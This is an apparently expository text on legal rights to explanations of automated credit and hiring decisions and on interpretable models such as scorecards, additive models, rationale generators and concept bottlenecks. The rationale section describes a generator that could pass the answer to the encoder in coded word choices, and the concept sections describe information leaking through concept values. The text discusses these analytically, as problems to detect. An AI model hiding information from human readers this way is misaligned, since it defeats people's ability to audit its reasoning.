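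Many decisions involve two companies, which makes it harder to say who decided. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that lenders use to accept or refuse customers. In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox. Without this rule, applicants could have had no one to ask for an explanation, because the lender may not know how the agency reached the score and the agency could say it had made no decision.

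The case concerned credit, but its reasoning might also cover a company that sells hiring scores, if recruiters follow them closely. The case did not settle how much information the person could demand.

### The ten-euro contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what explanation people rejected by an automated decision are owed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from having to disclose more.

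In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the law. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not let her understand how it had arrived at her score. Vienna's city council then refused to enforce the ruling, saying the agency had already told her enough. CK sued the council, and the Vienna court hearing that case asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to disclose.

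The Vienna court also saw clear signs that the information was false. The agency had sent CK a score showing very good credit, yet she had been refused on the basis of an assessment that she could not pay ten euros a month. If the information was false, the explanation was unfaithful, and understanding it would not have helped CK challenge the decision.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court recommended disclosing CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check her result.

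The Court of Justice of the European Union set a different standard. A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. People must be able to understand which of their data the company used and, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how the company used them. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow either. But a company cannot use a system's complexity as a reason not to explain it.

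The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. For the screening table, an employer could list the three recorded features and add that the applicant would have passed with both experience and the skills test. A separate part of Article 15 gives people the right to check the data itself, so an explanation does not replace access to the file.

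The words "actually applied" come close to legally requiring explanations to be faithful. Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain how it obtained the result that the operator used, including why that result differed from the score it sent to CK. But the Court did not say how accurate a simplified explanation must be.

The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied a person access to information when disclosure would compromise a trade secret. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

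### Newer European rules for credit and high-risk AI

Borrowers can more easily invoke their right under the new Consumer Credit Directive. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, points out that Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so a lender cannot avoid the article by having an employee make the final decision. Borrowers can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also express their view and request a review.

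The directive's provisions apply from 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' blog article *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). EU countries had to write them into national law a year earlier. The directive also limits the assessment to relevant information about a person's finances and economic circumstances, so a borrower who learns that a lender used other information has grounds to object.

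Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on the output of high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. The affected person can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, and Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring. It could matter more to job applicants, because Article 22 of the GDPR may not cover a genuine decision that a recruiter makes with the help of a score.

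According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the EU has postponed the duties for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Until then, the GDPR is the stronger basis for a job applicant's request.

### Reasons and audits in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but its credit law has required reasons for refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must give the specific principal reasons or tell the person how to request them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars stating that this requirement also applied to lenders using complex algorithms. It withdrew them in May 2025, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes, but the statute remains in place.

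A list of reasons can be accurate and still mislead someone who wants to improve their result. If an employer using the screening table ranked the reasons by how many points an applicant would gain from fixing each one alone, the employment gap would come first, even though closing it never turns a rejection into a pass.

In New York City, an employer that uses an automated tool to substantially assist hiring decisions must obtain an independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor compares results by sex, race and ethnicity. If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.6. For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, so the audit can detect some effects of ranking. But the law sets no minimum ratio and does not entitle a rejected candidate to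 an explanation.

Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, and it prohibits uses that discriminate. Colorado's law on automated decisions, SB 26-189, takes effect in January 2027.

Applicants can also sue under older discrimination laws. Employers using Workday's screening software rejected more than 100 of Derek Mobley's job applications. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he alleged that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal judge in California let Mobley pursue claims that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. These preliminary rulings did not find that the software discriminated, but they show that a software company may have to defend its role in hiring in court. A lawsuit can also force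 the company to disclose evidence that an explanation given to one applicant would not contain.

The rules serve the three purposes of an explanation to different degrees:

| Rule | Correct false data | Contest the decision | Do better next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes | Yes, for most solely automated decisions | Yes, if the explanation includes what would have changed the result |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Through the GDPR | Yes, by requesting a review | Depends on the explanation |
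| AI Act, Article 86 | Through the GDPR | Gives reasons but no review | Depends on the explanation |
| US credit law | Yes, for credit reports | Gives reasons but no general right to a review | Partly, through the stated reasons |
| New York City's audit law | No | No | No |

### Whether a lawful explanation is any use

Several recent papers argue that these rights give people less in practice than they appear to. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which a company complies formally but the customer learns nothing useful. For instance, telling loan applicants that a model gives income a 50% weight overall may confuse someone who was rejected because of their credit history.

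Górski would replace technical explanations with justifications. A judge must set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them, but need not describe the brain activity behind the ruling. A judge also cannot justify a ruling just by reporting an expert witness's conclusion, and Górski thinks a bank should not be able to do the same with a credit score. The bank should explain which data it used, why they were relevant and how they affected the decision.

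This would give customers something to contest, but a bank's justification could be plausible without reflecting how its model reached the decision. A higher court can test a judge's stated reasons and overturn a ruling that they do not support. The reasons a bank writes down do not affect how its model computes scores, so someone also has to check the justification against the model.

Existing explanation methods may not be accurate enough for that check. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) found that different areas of law need explanations with different properties, and that current methods do not fully provide them, especially correctness and confidence estimates. According to SmarterArticles, a 2026 systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most research meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so. *An Uninterpretable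 Right* calls the rights reassuring but misleading, because legal and machine reasoning do not match.

There is less evidence about how recipients react. Górski cites experiments in which lawyers struggled to interpret passages where software had marked the most influential words. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked legal experts to assess explanations, intended for a layperson, of a loan decision, and cautions that its sample was small. None of these studies tested people who had just been refused a job or a loan.

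An explanation nobody can use arguably does not meet the legal standard. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court held that the main purpose of explaining an automated decision is to let people express their view and contest the decision effectively. On this reading, companies that send a list of weights are complying badly, and better methods could help them. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) identifies the properties that the AI Act requires of an explanation and ranks methods by how well they provide them.

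Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already supports more than conventional explanations. On their reading, people should be able to see their data, submit further evidence, learn whether equally good models would give them different results, and try a limited number of alternative inputs. Courts have not yet fully adopted this interpretation. Górski notes that European courts have generally allowed companies to describe their systems in general terms, without giving people enough information to recalculate their scores.

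Companies can object that training extra models and reviewing new evidence costs money, and that letting people query a model could expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues respond that the right to contest a decision is meaningless without such evidence, and that a company unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. Limiting the number of queries would keep most of a large model's behaviour hidden.

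Enforcement is a harder problem. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after CK won in the Austrian court, and the Vienna court then still had to apply the ruling to her case. Few people would pursue a case over a ten-euro contract for that long. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) propose treating explanations of credit scores as a public good and creating an intermediary to handle them. The intermediary could compare complaints about the same model and find errors that no single applicant could prove.

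## Choosing a model people can read

An employer or lender that must give people reasons for its decisions can use an interpretable model, whose calculations also serve as the explanation. It then has to choose a form for the model and find out whether the model is less accurate than a black box.

### Scorecards and rule lists

A scorecard gives points for a few yes-or-no facts, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark or a table of risks. Criminologists had one for predicting parole violations in 1928, and doctors have designed hundreds since. A scorecard with one point for experience, one for the skills test and a pass mark of two reproduces all eight decisions in the screening table without using the employment gap.

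Good scorecards are hard to design by hand. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding items. Fitting a logistic regression and rounding its weights is quicker but tends to give inaccurate models. RiskSLIM, a program by Berk Ustun and Rudin, searches for whole-number points between −10 and 10 that fit past cases well, and penalizes each item on the card. For predicting whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years, it produced a five-item card. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, for example, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A total of 0 means a 26.9% risk, 1 means 50%, and the maximum of 4 means 95.3%.

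A rule list works through if-then rules in order and stops at the first one that applies. Rudin gives this example, which predicts arrest within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

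A program called CORELS learned this list from records in Broward County, Florida. Its error rates there are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ (lambda) is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, each rule has to reduce errors by at least 1% of all cases to earn its place. Suppose the eight applicant types in the screening table are equally common. Rejecting everyone misclassifies two types out of eight, which gives a value of 0.25. The rule "pass if experience and skills test" misclassifies nobody, so its value is just λ, and the program keeps the rule unless λ is above 0.25.

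Older programs add conditions one at a time, and Rudin warns that they may use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them untested. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

### Additive models

A generalized additive model replaces fixed points with a curve for each feature. Risk can then rise slowly with age up to 60, for example, and steeply afterwards. The formula is

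score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where β₀ is a constant, x₁ to xₙ are the features, and each f is the curve for one feature. Some models also include selected pairwise terms, written fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), whose value depends on two features together. If the model predicts a probability, a final step converts the score using 1 / (1 + e^−score), so a score of 0 becomes 50%.

In the screening table, each feature is either present or absent, so its curve reduces to a single number. The additive model with the lowest squared error on the eight scores, weighting every row equally, is 12.5 + 27.5E + 27.5T + 15G, where each letter is 1 if the applicant has the feature and 0 if not.

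| Favourable features present | Actual score | Additive model | With experience-by-test term | Scorecard points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 12.5 | 22.5 | 0 |
| E | 30 | 40 | 30 | 1 |
| T | 30 | 40 | 30 | 1 |
| G | 40 | 27.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| E and T | 80 | 67.5 | 77.5 | 2 |
| E and G | 45 | 55 | 45 | 1 |
| T and G | 45 | 55 | 45 | 1 |
| E, T and G | 90 | 82.5 | 92.5 | 2 |
| Pass mark | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2 |

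The additive model wrongly passes two types of applicant: those with no gap who have either experience or the skills test, but not both. Experience actually adds 5 or 10 points without the skills test and 45 or 50 with it. The model has to add the average, 27.5, for everyone with experience, which is too much for applicants without the skills test and too little for those with it.

Adding one pairwise term for experience and the skills test fixes this. The formula becomes 22.5 + 7.5E + 7.5T + 15G + 40(E × T). Every score is then within 2.5 points of the original, and every decision is right.

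The scorecard also gets every decision right, although it has no pairwise term. It only has to separate passes from rejections, whereas the additive model has to match the scores. But an employer who interviews only the highest scorers could not use the scorecard, because it gives the same two points to applicants with 80 and applicants with 90.

### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

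Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) are additive models that learn their curves from many small decision trees. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released the first software for them, using the same method as the additive models in the pneumonia study. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, describe the steps:

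1. The program starts with a constant, so its prediction is the same for every case. For a yes-or-no outcome, the constant is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of past cases in which the answer was yes.
2. It calculates the remaining errors and fits a very small decision tree to them, using only one feature.
3. It adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the model, such as 1%, recalculates the errors and moves to the next feature.
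4. It cycles through the features up to thousands of times, and stops when predictions on held-back cases no longer improve.
5. It adds together all the trees for each feature to make one curve.
6. It tests every pair of features against the remaining errors, picks the most useful pairs up to a limit set by the user, and fits terms for them in the same way.
7. It shifts each curve and pairwise term so that its average over the training data is zero, and adds the difference to the constant.

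The steps are small so that the order of the features hardly matters. With large steps, the model would attribute effects shared by several features to the first one.

In the screening table, the additive model's errors range from 7.5 to 12.5 points. A term for experience and the skills test together can correct each score by 10 points, while a term for either of the other two pairs can correct it by only 1.25. The program would therefore pick the first pair.

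After the final shift, the constant is 47.5, the average score. Experience adds 13.75 points and lacking it subtracts 13.75, and the skills test works the same way. Having no employment gap adds 7.5 points, and having one subtracts 7.5. The pairwise term adds 10 points for applicants with both experience and the test, or with neither, and subtracts 10 for those with only one.

This gives the same predictions as the formula with 40(E × T), but experience appears to be worth 27.5 points in one version and 7.5 in the other. Shifting the averages to zero determines which version the software displays. A person still has to read the curve for experience and the pairwise term together to know how much experience adds to a given applicant's score.

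Hsiao and colleagues show how reading the curves can reveal a mistake. They trained an EBM on 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, to predict where the ground would slide sideways. According to one curve, groundwater less than 0.7 metres below the surface made sliding less likely, although it should make sliding more likely. The training data included only 21 such sites, and the ground had slid at two of them. They replaced the parts of the model that contradicted physics, which reduced accuracy by 4–5%. The test data came from the same earthquake, so it probably shared the misleading pattern, and the repaired model might do better elsewhere.

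### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, and that researchers should stop trying to explain black boxes for this purpose. The first reason is that an explanation may not be faithful to the model. If it agrees with a black box 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, who has no way of knowing. An interpretable model avoids this problem because people can see the calculation itself.

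Rudin adds that people often have to combine a prediction with facts outside the data. The COMPAS score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges are supposed to allow for that themselves. A judge who cannot see the formula may not realise this is missing, or know how far to adjust the risk.

Complicated models also leave more room for clerical errors. If staff mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of 130-question COMPAS forms will contain at least one error. Rudin cites cases where such errors affected bail decisions. This argues against long questionnaires more than against black boxes, since a scorecard with 130 items would have the same problem.

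These advantages might not justify using a model that makes many more mistakes. London argues that choosing a less accurate medical model harms patients. Rudin replies that when data consist of meaningful features, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by interpreting the results to find and correct faults in the data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO asked contest entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well on the data, and a team that entered an additive model won a prize.

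Rudin accepts that some high-stakes decision might need a black box, but had not come across one. One proposal is to ban black boxes from certain decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Even a buyer who rejects the rest of Rudin's argument could then see how much accuracy the black box adds. Rudin expects companies to resist, because it is hard to charge for each use of a three-rule model that anyone can copy.

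### Many equally good models

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models to exist. Limited data is usually not enough to identify one best model. Many models may fit the data almost equally well but make different predictions for some people. Researchers call this collection of models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model.

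Suppose every past applicant in an employer's records had both experience and the skills test, or had neither. The rules "pass if experience", "pass if skills test" and "pass if both" would then fit the records equally well, and so would many complicated models. The employer could choose a readable model without losing accuracy on the records.

But the choice matters to a new applicant who has experience but has not taken the test. Only one of the three rules would pass this applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues treat such disagreement as grounds for contesting a decision. Rudin sees it as an advantage, because an expert can choose the model that makes the most sense. Both can be right, but the employer needs a reason besides accuracy for choosing one rule over the others, and being able to read the rule does not give it one.

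The theory does not guarantee that a simple model will be accurate on any particular dataset. Rudin presents it as a hypothesis, supported by how often very different algorithms achieve similar results. A readable weight also does not show what causes the outcome. When features are correlated, equally accurate models can give them very different weights. A feature unrelated to the outcome, called a suppressor variable, can also receive a weight because it cancels out noise in another feature.

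### What readability costs on tabular data

The evidence on accuracy is best for tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column a feature. Nori and colleagues originally tested EBMs against two kinds of boosted trees (many small trees trained to correct one another's errors), random forests and logistic regression. EBMs had the highest or joint highest AUC on four of five datasets. All the models used their default settings, and five datasets are too few to establish which model is generally most accurate.

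*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs performed clearly best at predicting numbers. They had only a slight advantage at choosing between two categories, and most of the other methods were hard to distinguish by performance on that task. An organisation making yes-or-no decisions may therefore lose little accuracy by using a shorter model. For example, programs that searched for the best small decision tree produced much smaller trees than the standard method, with only slightly lower accuracy. The study did not include black boxes, so it does not show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by choosing a readable model over one of them.

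TabArena, a public benchmark, does compare the two. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represented realistic tasks. One of its measures is improvability, which *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given method's, averaged over the tasks. On a leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), improvability was 16.4% for the best version of the EBM and 38.7% for linear models, which give each feature a fixed weight. TabM, a neural network, scored 11.6% with its default settings.

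If an EBM has an AUC of 0.900, an improvement of 16.4% would bring it to about 0.916. That difference is small, but it may be too large where each additional error harms someone. The measure also compares the EBM with the best method on each dataset, and no single black box could match that standard on all of them. It can also exaggerate tiny differences, as Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) points out for two datasets on which models already have an AUC above 0.997.

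The best black boxes have improved considerably since Rudin wrote. TabPFN-3.5 is a neural network with 220 million adjustable numbers. Its developers train it in advance so that it can make predictions about a new table without further training. Its most accurate version has a TabArena rating of 1910, compared with 1404 for the best boosted trees. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a gap this large means the higher-rated model wins about 95% of comparisons. Rudin's claim that interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes is therefore weaker as a general rule than it was when boosted trees were the main competition.

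Whether a readable model is less accurate than a black box depends on the dataset. In the pneumonia study, the additive models scored slightly higher than the black boxes tested with them, but on the Christchurch data, the EBM was right 80% of the time and boosted trees 84%. An organisation can find out by training both kinds of model on its own data.

A benchmark also cannot measure all the benefits of readability. For example, a model would score higher on TabArena for learning the asthma pattern. Because the datasets are fixed, nobody can use what they learn from a readable model to correct the data. Such corrections were the main source of improvement in Rudin's electrical grid project.

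### When a readable model is too large to read

The number of possible terms in an additive model grows quickly with the number of features. The Christchurch model has five features, which give five curves and ten pairwise terms. A model of the pneumonia data, with 46 features, could have 46 curves and 1,035 pairwise terms. Users therefore limit the number of pairs. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes training a full model first and then having experts remove or add terms, even if accuracy falls. EBMs can also include terms for three features at once, but according to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), the overall explanation does not display them.

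A single decision by a large model can still have a short explanation. Rudin describes a lender that refuses a loan if any one of a set of conditions holds, such as four or more bad past trades, or a recent missed payment together with a high share of missed payments. Even if the model had hundreds of conditions, any one that applied would fully justify a refusal. But an auditor would have to read them all, and a borrower who fixes the stated problem might be refused under another condition.

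*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) proposes a test to replace the usual "we know it when we see it". A model passes if someone can divide it into parts and state what each part does, with evidence that the intended audience can check. They must also explain each step at which the parts combine, until the explanation covers the whole model. The screening model with a pairwise term passes easily because it has four terms with known values, and an applicant gets through the screen if those terms plus the constant total at least 50.

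People probably couldn't understand a linear model with 10,000 features. Each weight is easy to explain, but knowing that the model adds up 10,000 contributions doesn't give people a useful picture of it. They might understand it if the features formed meaningful groups, such as a patient's medications and laboratory results. Merry and colleagues used such groups to explain PREDICT, a heart-risk model with 12 features and three pairwise terms. About a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use PREDICT.

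The test makes disputes about readability more precise, but it still depends on a judgement about what the audience understands. The explanation of PREDICT was for academics familiar with predictive models, so it does not show that a patient could follow it. A model that fails the test may still be explainable, because the researchers offer the test as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. A model can also pass the test and be wrong about the world, as the Christchurch model was in its groundwater curve.

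Most neural networks are hard to divide in this way. Merry and colleagues consider a tiny one with four inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output. Its 336 connections can form about 10^101 subsets, and nothing in its structure shows which subsets do something meaningful.

### Images and text

The readable models that work for tables do not suit raw images and text. An additive model of a photograph would have a curve for the brightness of each pixel, but a pixel that shows a cat's ear in one photograph may show the sofa in the next. Using fewer pixels would not help, and Rudin agrees that this kind of simplicity makes no sense for images. However, Rudin argues that researchers can build some readable structure into image networks without losing accuracy, for example by designing the networks to compare parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs.

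In *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, prefer interpretable models where they are feasible. But they acknowledge that large language models have no known interpretable form and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for understanding them.

An organisation can sometimes use a network to turn text or images into meaningful features, then apply a readable model to them. An employer might have a language model read each CV and record whether the applicant has experience, then use the two-point scorecard. Anyone could check the scorecard's arithmetic. But if the language model missed a job on a badly formatted CV, the total would be wrong, and only someone who compared the recorded features with the CV would notice.

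## Training a network to give reasons with its predictions

An employer can combine two separate programs, a language model that reads CVs and a scorecard that adds up the points, but a developer can also train both parts for the task as one system. One part turns raw text or an image into something people can read, such as a few selected words or a list of medical findings, and the other predicts from that alone. This design fits DARPA's strategy of deep explanation. The readable step is part of the calculation, unlike a post-hoc explanation, but people can still misread it.

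### Selecting the words that matter

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built a system of this kind for beer reviews. One network, the generator, selects words from the full review. These words are called the rationale, and a second network, the encoder, predicts the rating from them alone. For a five-star rating of a beer's appearance, the rationale might be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

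The training data contain ratings but no marked words. The training program adjusts both networks to minimise

(predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × words kept + λ₂ × switches

where a switch is any point at which the text changes from dropped words to kept ones, or back. The λ₁ term keeps rationales short, and the λ₂ term favours phrases over scattered words. Lei and colleagues used values of λ₁ around 0.0003, with λ₂ twice as large. At those values, ten consecutive words from the middle of a review cost 0.0042, and ten isolated words cost 0.015.

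An average review of 145 words has 2¹⁴⁵ possible rationales, far too many to compare. The program instead samples a few for each review and makes those with a lower loss more likely.

To test the rationales, the researchers used about 1,000 reviews in which people had marked the subject of each sentence. They measured the percentage of selected words that came from sentences on the right subject:

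| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model of words and word pairs | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Network with attention weights | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Rationale generator | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

All three methods selected similar amounts of text. The researchers trained on reviews chosen to weaken the correlation between how a beer looks and how it smells, which made the task easier. In ordinary reviews, a beer that looks good usually also smells good, so words about smell help to predict the rating for appearance.

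A rationale can also mislead people even though it is all the encoder saw. The generator reads the whole review, so it could work out the rating and pass it on in code, for example by keeping "the" for a good beer and "a" for a bad one. The encoder would learn the code during training. A single word from the middle of the review adds a penalty of only 0.0015, so the formula favours such a code over an informative phrase.

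The results for beer reviews suggest that this did not happen on a large scale, because arbitrary words would have come from all over the review. But the test would miss a code made of words from the right sentence. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey of the field, lists the condition that the words left out should not be enough to predict the answer, which could expose such a code. For example, if the rationale is only "the", the rest of the review still describes the beer, and another model could predict the rating from it.

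Even a rationale that passes this test does not explain why the generator chose those words, because the generator is a black box. The restriction can also reduce accuracy. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) repeated the beer experiment with an improved way of selecting words, and the model that read the full text still made the smallest errors.

Researchers have since applied the idea of predicting from readable text alone to images. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports competitive accuracy for a system in which a large model captions each image and a classifier uses only the caption. If developers leave the captioning model unchanged while they train the classifier, training cannot teach the captioning model to hide coded information in its captions. A caption may still omit or invent a detail, but a person can check it against the image.

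### Predicting named concepts first

Developers can also choose in advance which concepts an explanation can use. In a concept bottleneck model, a network predicts the values of named concepts, and a final model predicts the outcome from those values alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained one to grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis from X-rays. Its ten concepts included bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, which radiologists assess when they grade a knee.

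Suppose a simpler version has only these two concepts, each scored from 0 to 1. For one patient, the network gives 0.9 for bone spurs and 0.2 for joint narrowing. The final model gives them weights of 1 and 2, and predicts severe arthritis if the total is at least 2:

1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.3

The model therefore predicts that the arthritis is not severe. A doctor who looks at the X-ray and sees that the joint is clearly narrow can change 0.2 to 0.8:

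1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.5

The prediction is now severe arthritis.

A feature attribution for the original prediction might show that bone spurs contributed 0.9 and narrowing 0.4, compared with a reference case that had neither. The doctor might think 0.4 was too low, but changing that number would not change the prediction, so the doctor could only accept or reject the whole result. With the bottleneck, the doctor can correct one finding, and the model will combine it with the rest of the evidence.

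The doctor can also ask what would change the result. With bone spurs at 0.9, the model predicts severe arthritis whenever narrowing is at least 0.55. Correcting the value for bone spurs alone would not be enough, because the total could only reach 1.4. These answers describe the model and may not be true of the disease. Koh and colleagues point out that swelling could help a model predict arthritis even if it doesn't cause arthritis, so correcting the value for swelling might improve the prediction even if reducing the swelling did nothing for the arthritis.

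They compared three ways to train the system:

- Independent training teaches the final model using the true concept values in the training data.
- Sequential training teaches it using the concept network's predictions, including the mistakes.
- Joint training adjusts both parts together to minimise outcome error + λ × concept error.

In joint training, λ determines how much weight the concepts get. If λ is zero, the system is an ordinary network whose internal values need not correspond to any concept.

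Replacing only two predicted concepts with their recorded values reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. Independent training worked best when the researchers corrected all ten concepts, but slightly worse than the alternatives when they corrected none. With joint training and a λ of only 0.01, corrections made the predictions slightly worse, because the concept values no longer matched their names well. The researchers simulated these corrections by copying values from the dataset, so the experiment does not show how well a doctor would work with the model.

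Koh and colleagues also tested whether simple models, called linear probes, could read each concept from the internal numbers of an already trained ordinary network. On bird photographs, the probes got 9% of concept labels wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck. Even an accurate probe would not show how to change one concept inside the network without changing the others.

### Concepts that carry hidden information

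Correcting a concept's value works as expected only if the value represents that concept alone. Suppose the network has learned to give bone spurs 0.9 when the knee also has calcification and 0.7 when it does not. The final model can use this difference to improve its predictions, even though calcification is not on its list of concepts, which researchers call leakage. The doctor would take 0.9 to mean that the network was fairly sure about bone spurs, and by changing it to 1 would unknowingly erase the information about calcification.

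Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that a network's concept predictions can carry information beyond the concepts themselves. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a network to predict two concepts, whether a digit was a four and whether it was a five. The true answer was always no, so the concepts could not help tell odd digits from even ones. But a second network that saw only the two predicted probabilities got odd or even right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

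The probabilities were useful because they depended on how closely each digit resembled a four or a five. The concept network had finished training before the odd-or-even task began, so leakage can occur without joint training.

Another of their experiments used three unrelated yes-or-no facts, with the outcome being yes if at least two were true. The bottleneck had concepts for only two of the facts. When these two agree, they determine the outcome, but in half of all cases they disagree and the outcome depends on the third. Perfect knowledge of the two facts therefore gives an AUC of only 0.875. The bottleneck scored 0.999, so its two concept values must have contained information about the third fact. Someone reading those values would wrongly conclude that the two named facts almost completely determined the outcome.

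One remedy is to round every concept value to yes or no. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the outcome that rounding removes:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the outcome, c the rounded concepts, ĉ the unrounded ones, and H the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when the concepts are known. In the experiment with three facts, accurate rounded concepts leave an average uncertainty of half a bit, because the outcome is a coin toss half the time. The unrounded values removed nearly all of that uncertainty, so the leakage was close to half a bit.

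Rounding may not be enough if there are many concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could carry a surprising amount of information about the digits. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves a related result for unrounded concepts. If a simple model can separate the classes using a network's internal description of each image, it can probably also separate them using random concepts, as long as the number of concepts grows in proportion to the length of the description. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model uses its concepts as people understand them.

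A better check is to correct the concepts and see whether the predictions improve. *Chat-CBM* (2025) reports that standard bottlenecks were very accurate on one dataset, but correcting their concepts did not help, which it attributes to severe leakage. A low leakage score can also be misleading on its own. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found almost no leakage in one, because that design predicted the outcome from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts did not explain the prediction.

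### Whether some leakage is acceptable

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate all leakage, because real concept lists are usually incomplete. For example, a model that must recognise reptiles needs to know about scales. If scales are not on its list, it can be accurate only by getting that information some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections, and proposes training the model to make good predictions when every concept has been corrected.

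People who use these models will rarely correct every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, tested what happens when only some are corrected. They trained models to identify 200 bird species using 50 named concepts and a side channel, a set of unnamed numbers for whatever the concepts leave out. They then corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders.

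With Espinosa Zarlenga's training method, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average error. But in 91.2% of the orders in which the concepts were corrected, the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections. When the researchers added a training penalty for any correction that increased the error, this figure fell to 51.4% and the worst increase shrank by 92.6%. The penalty barely changed accuracy, which stayed at about 78%.

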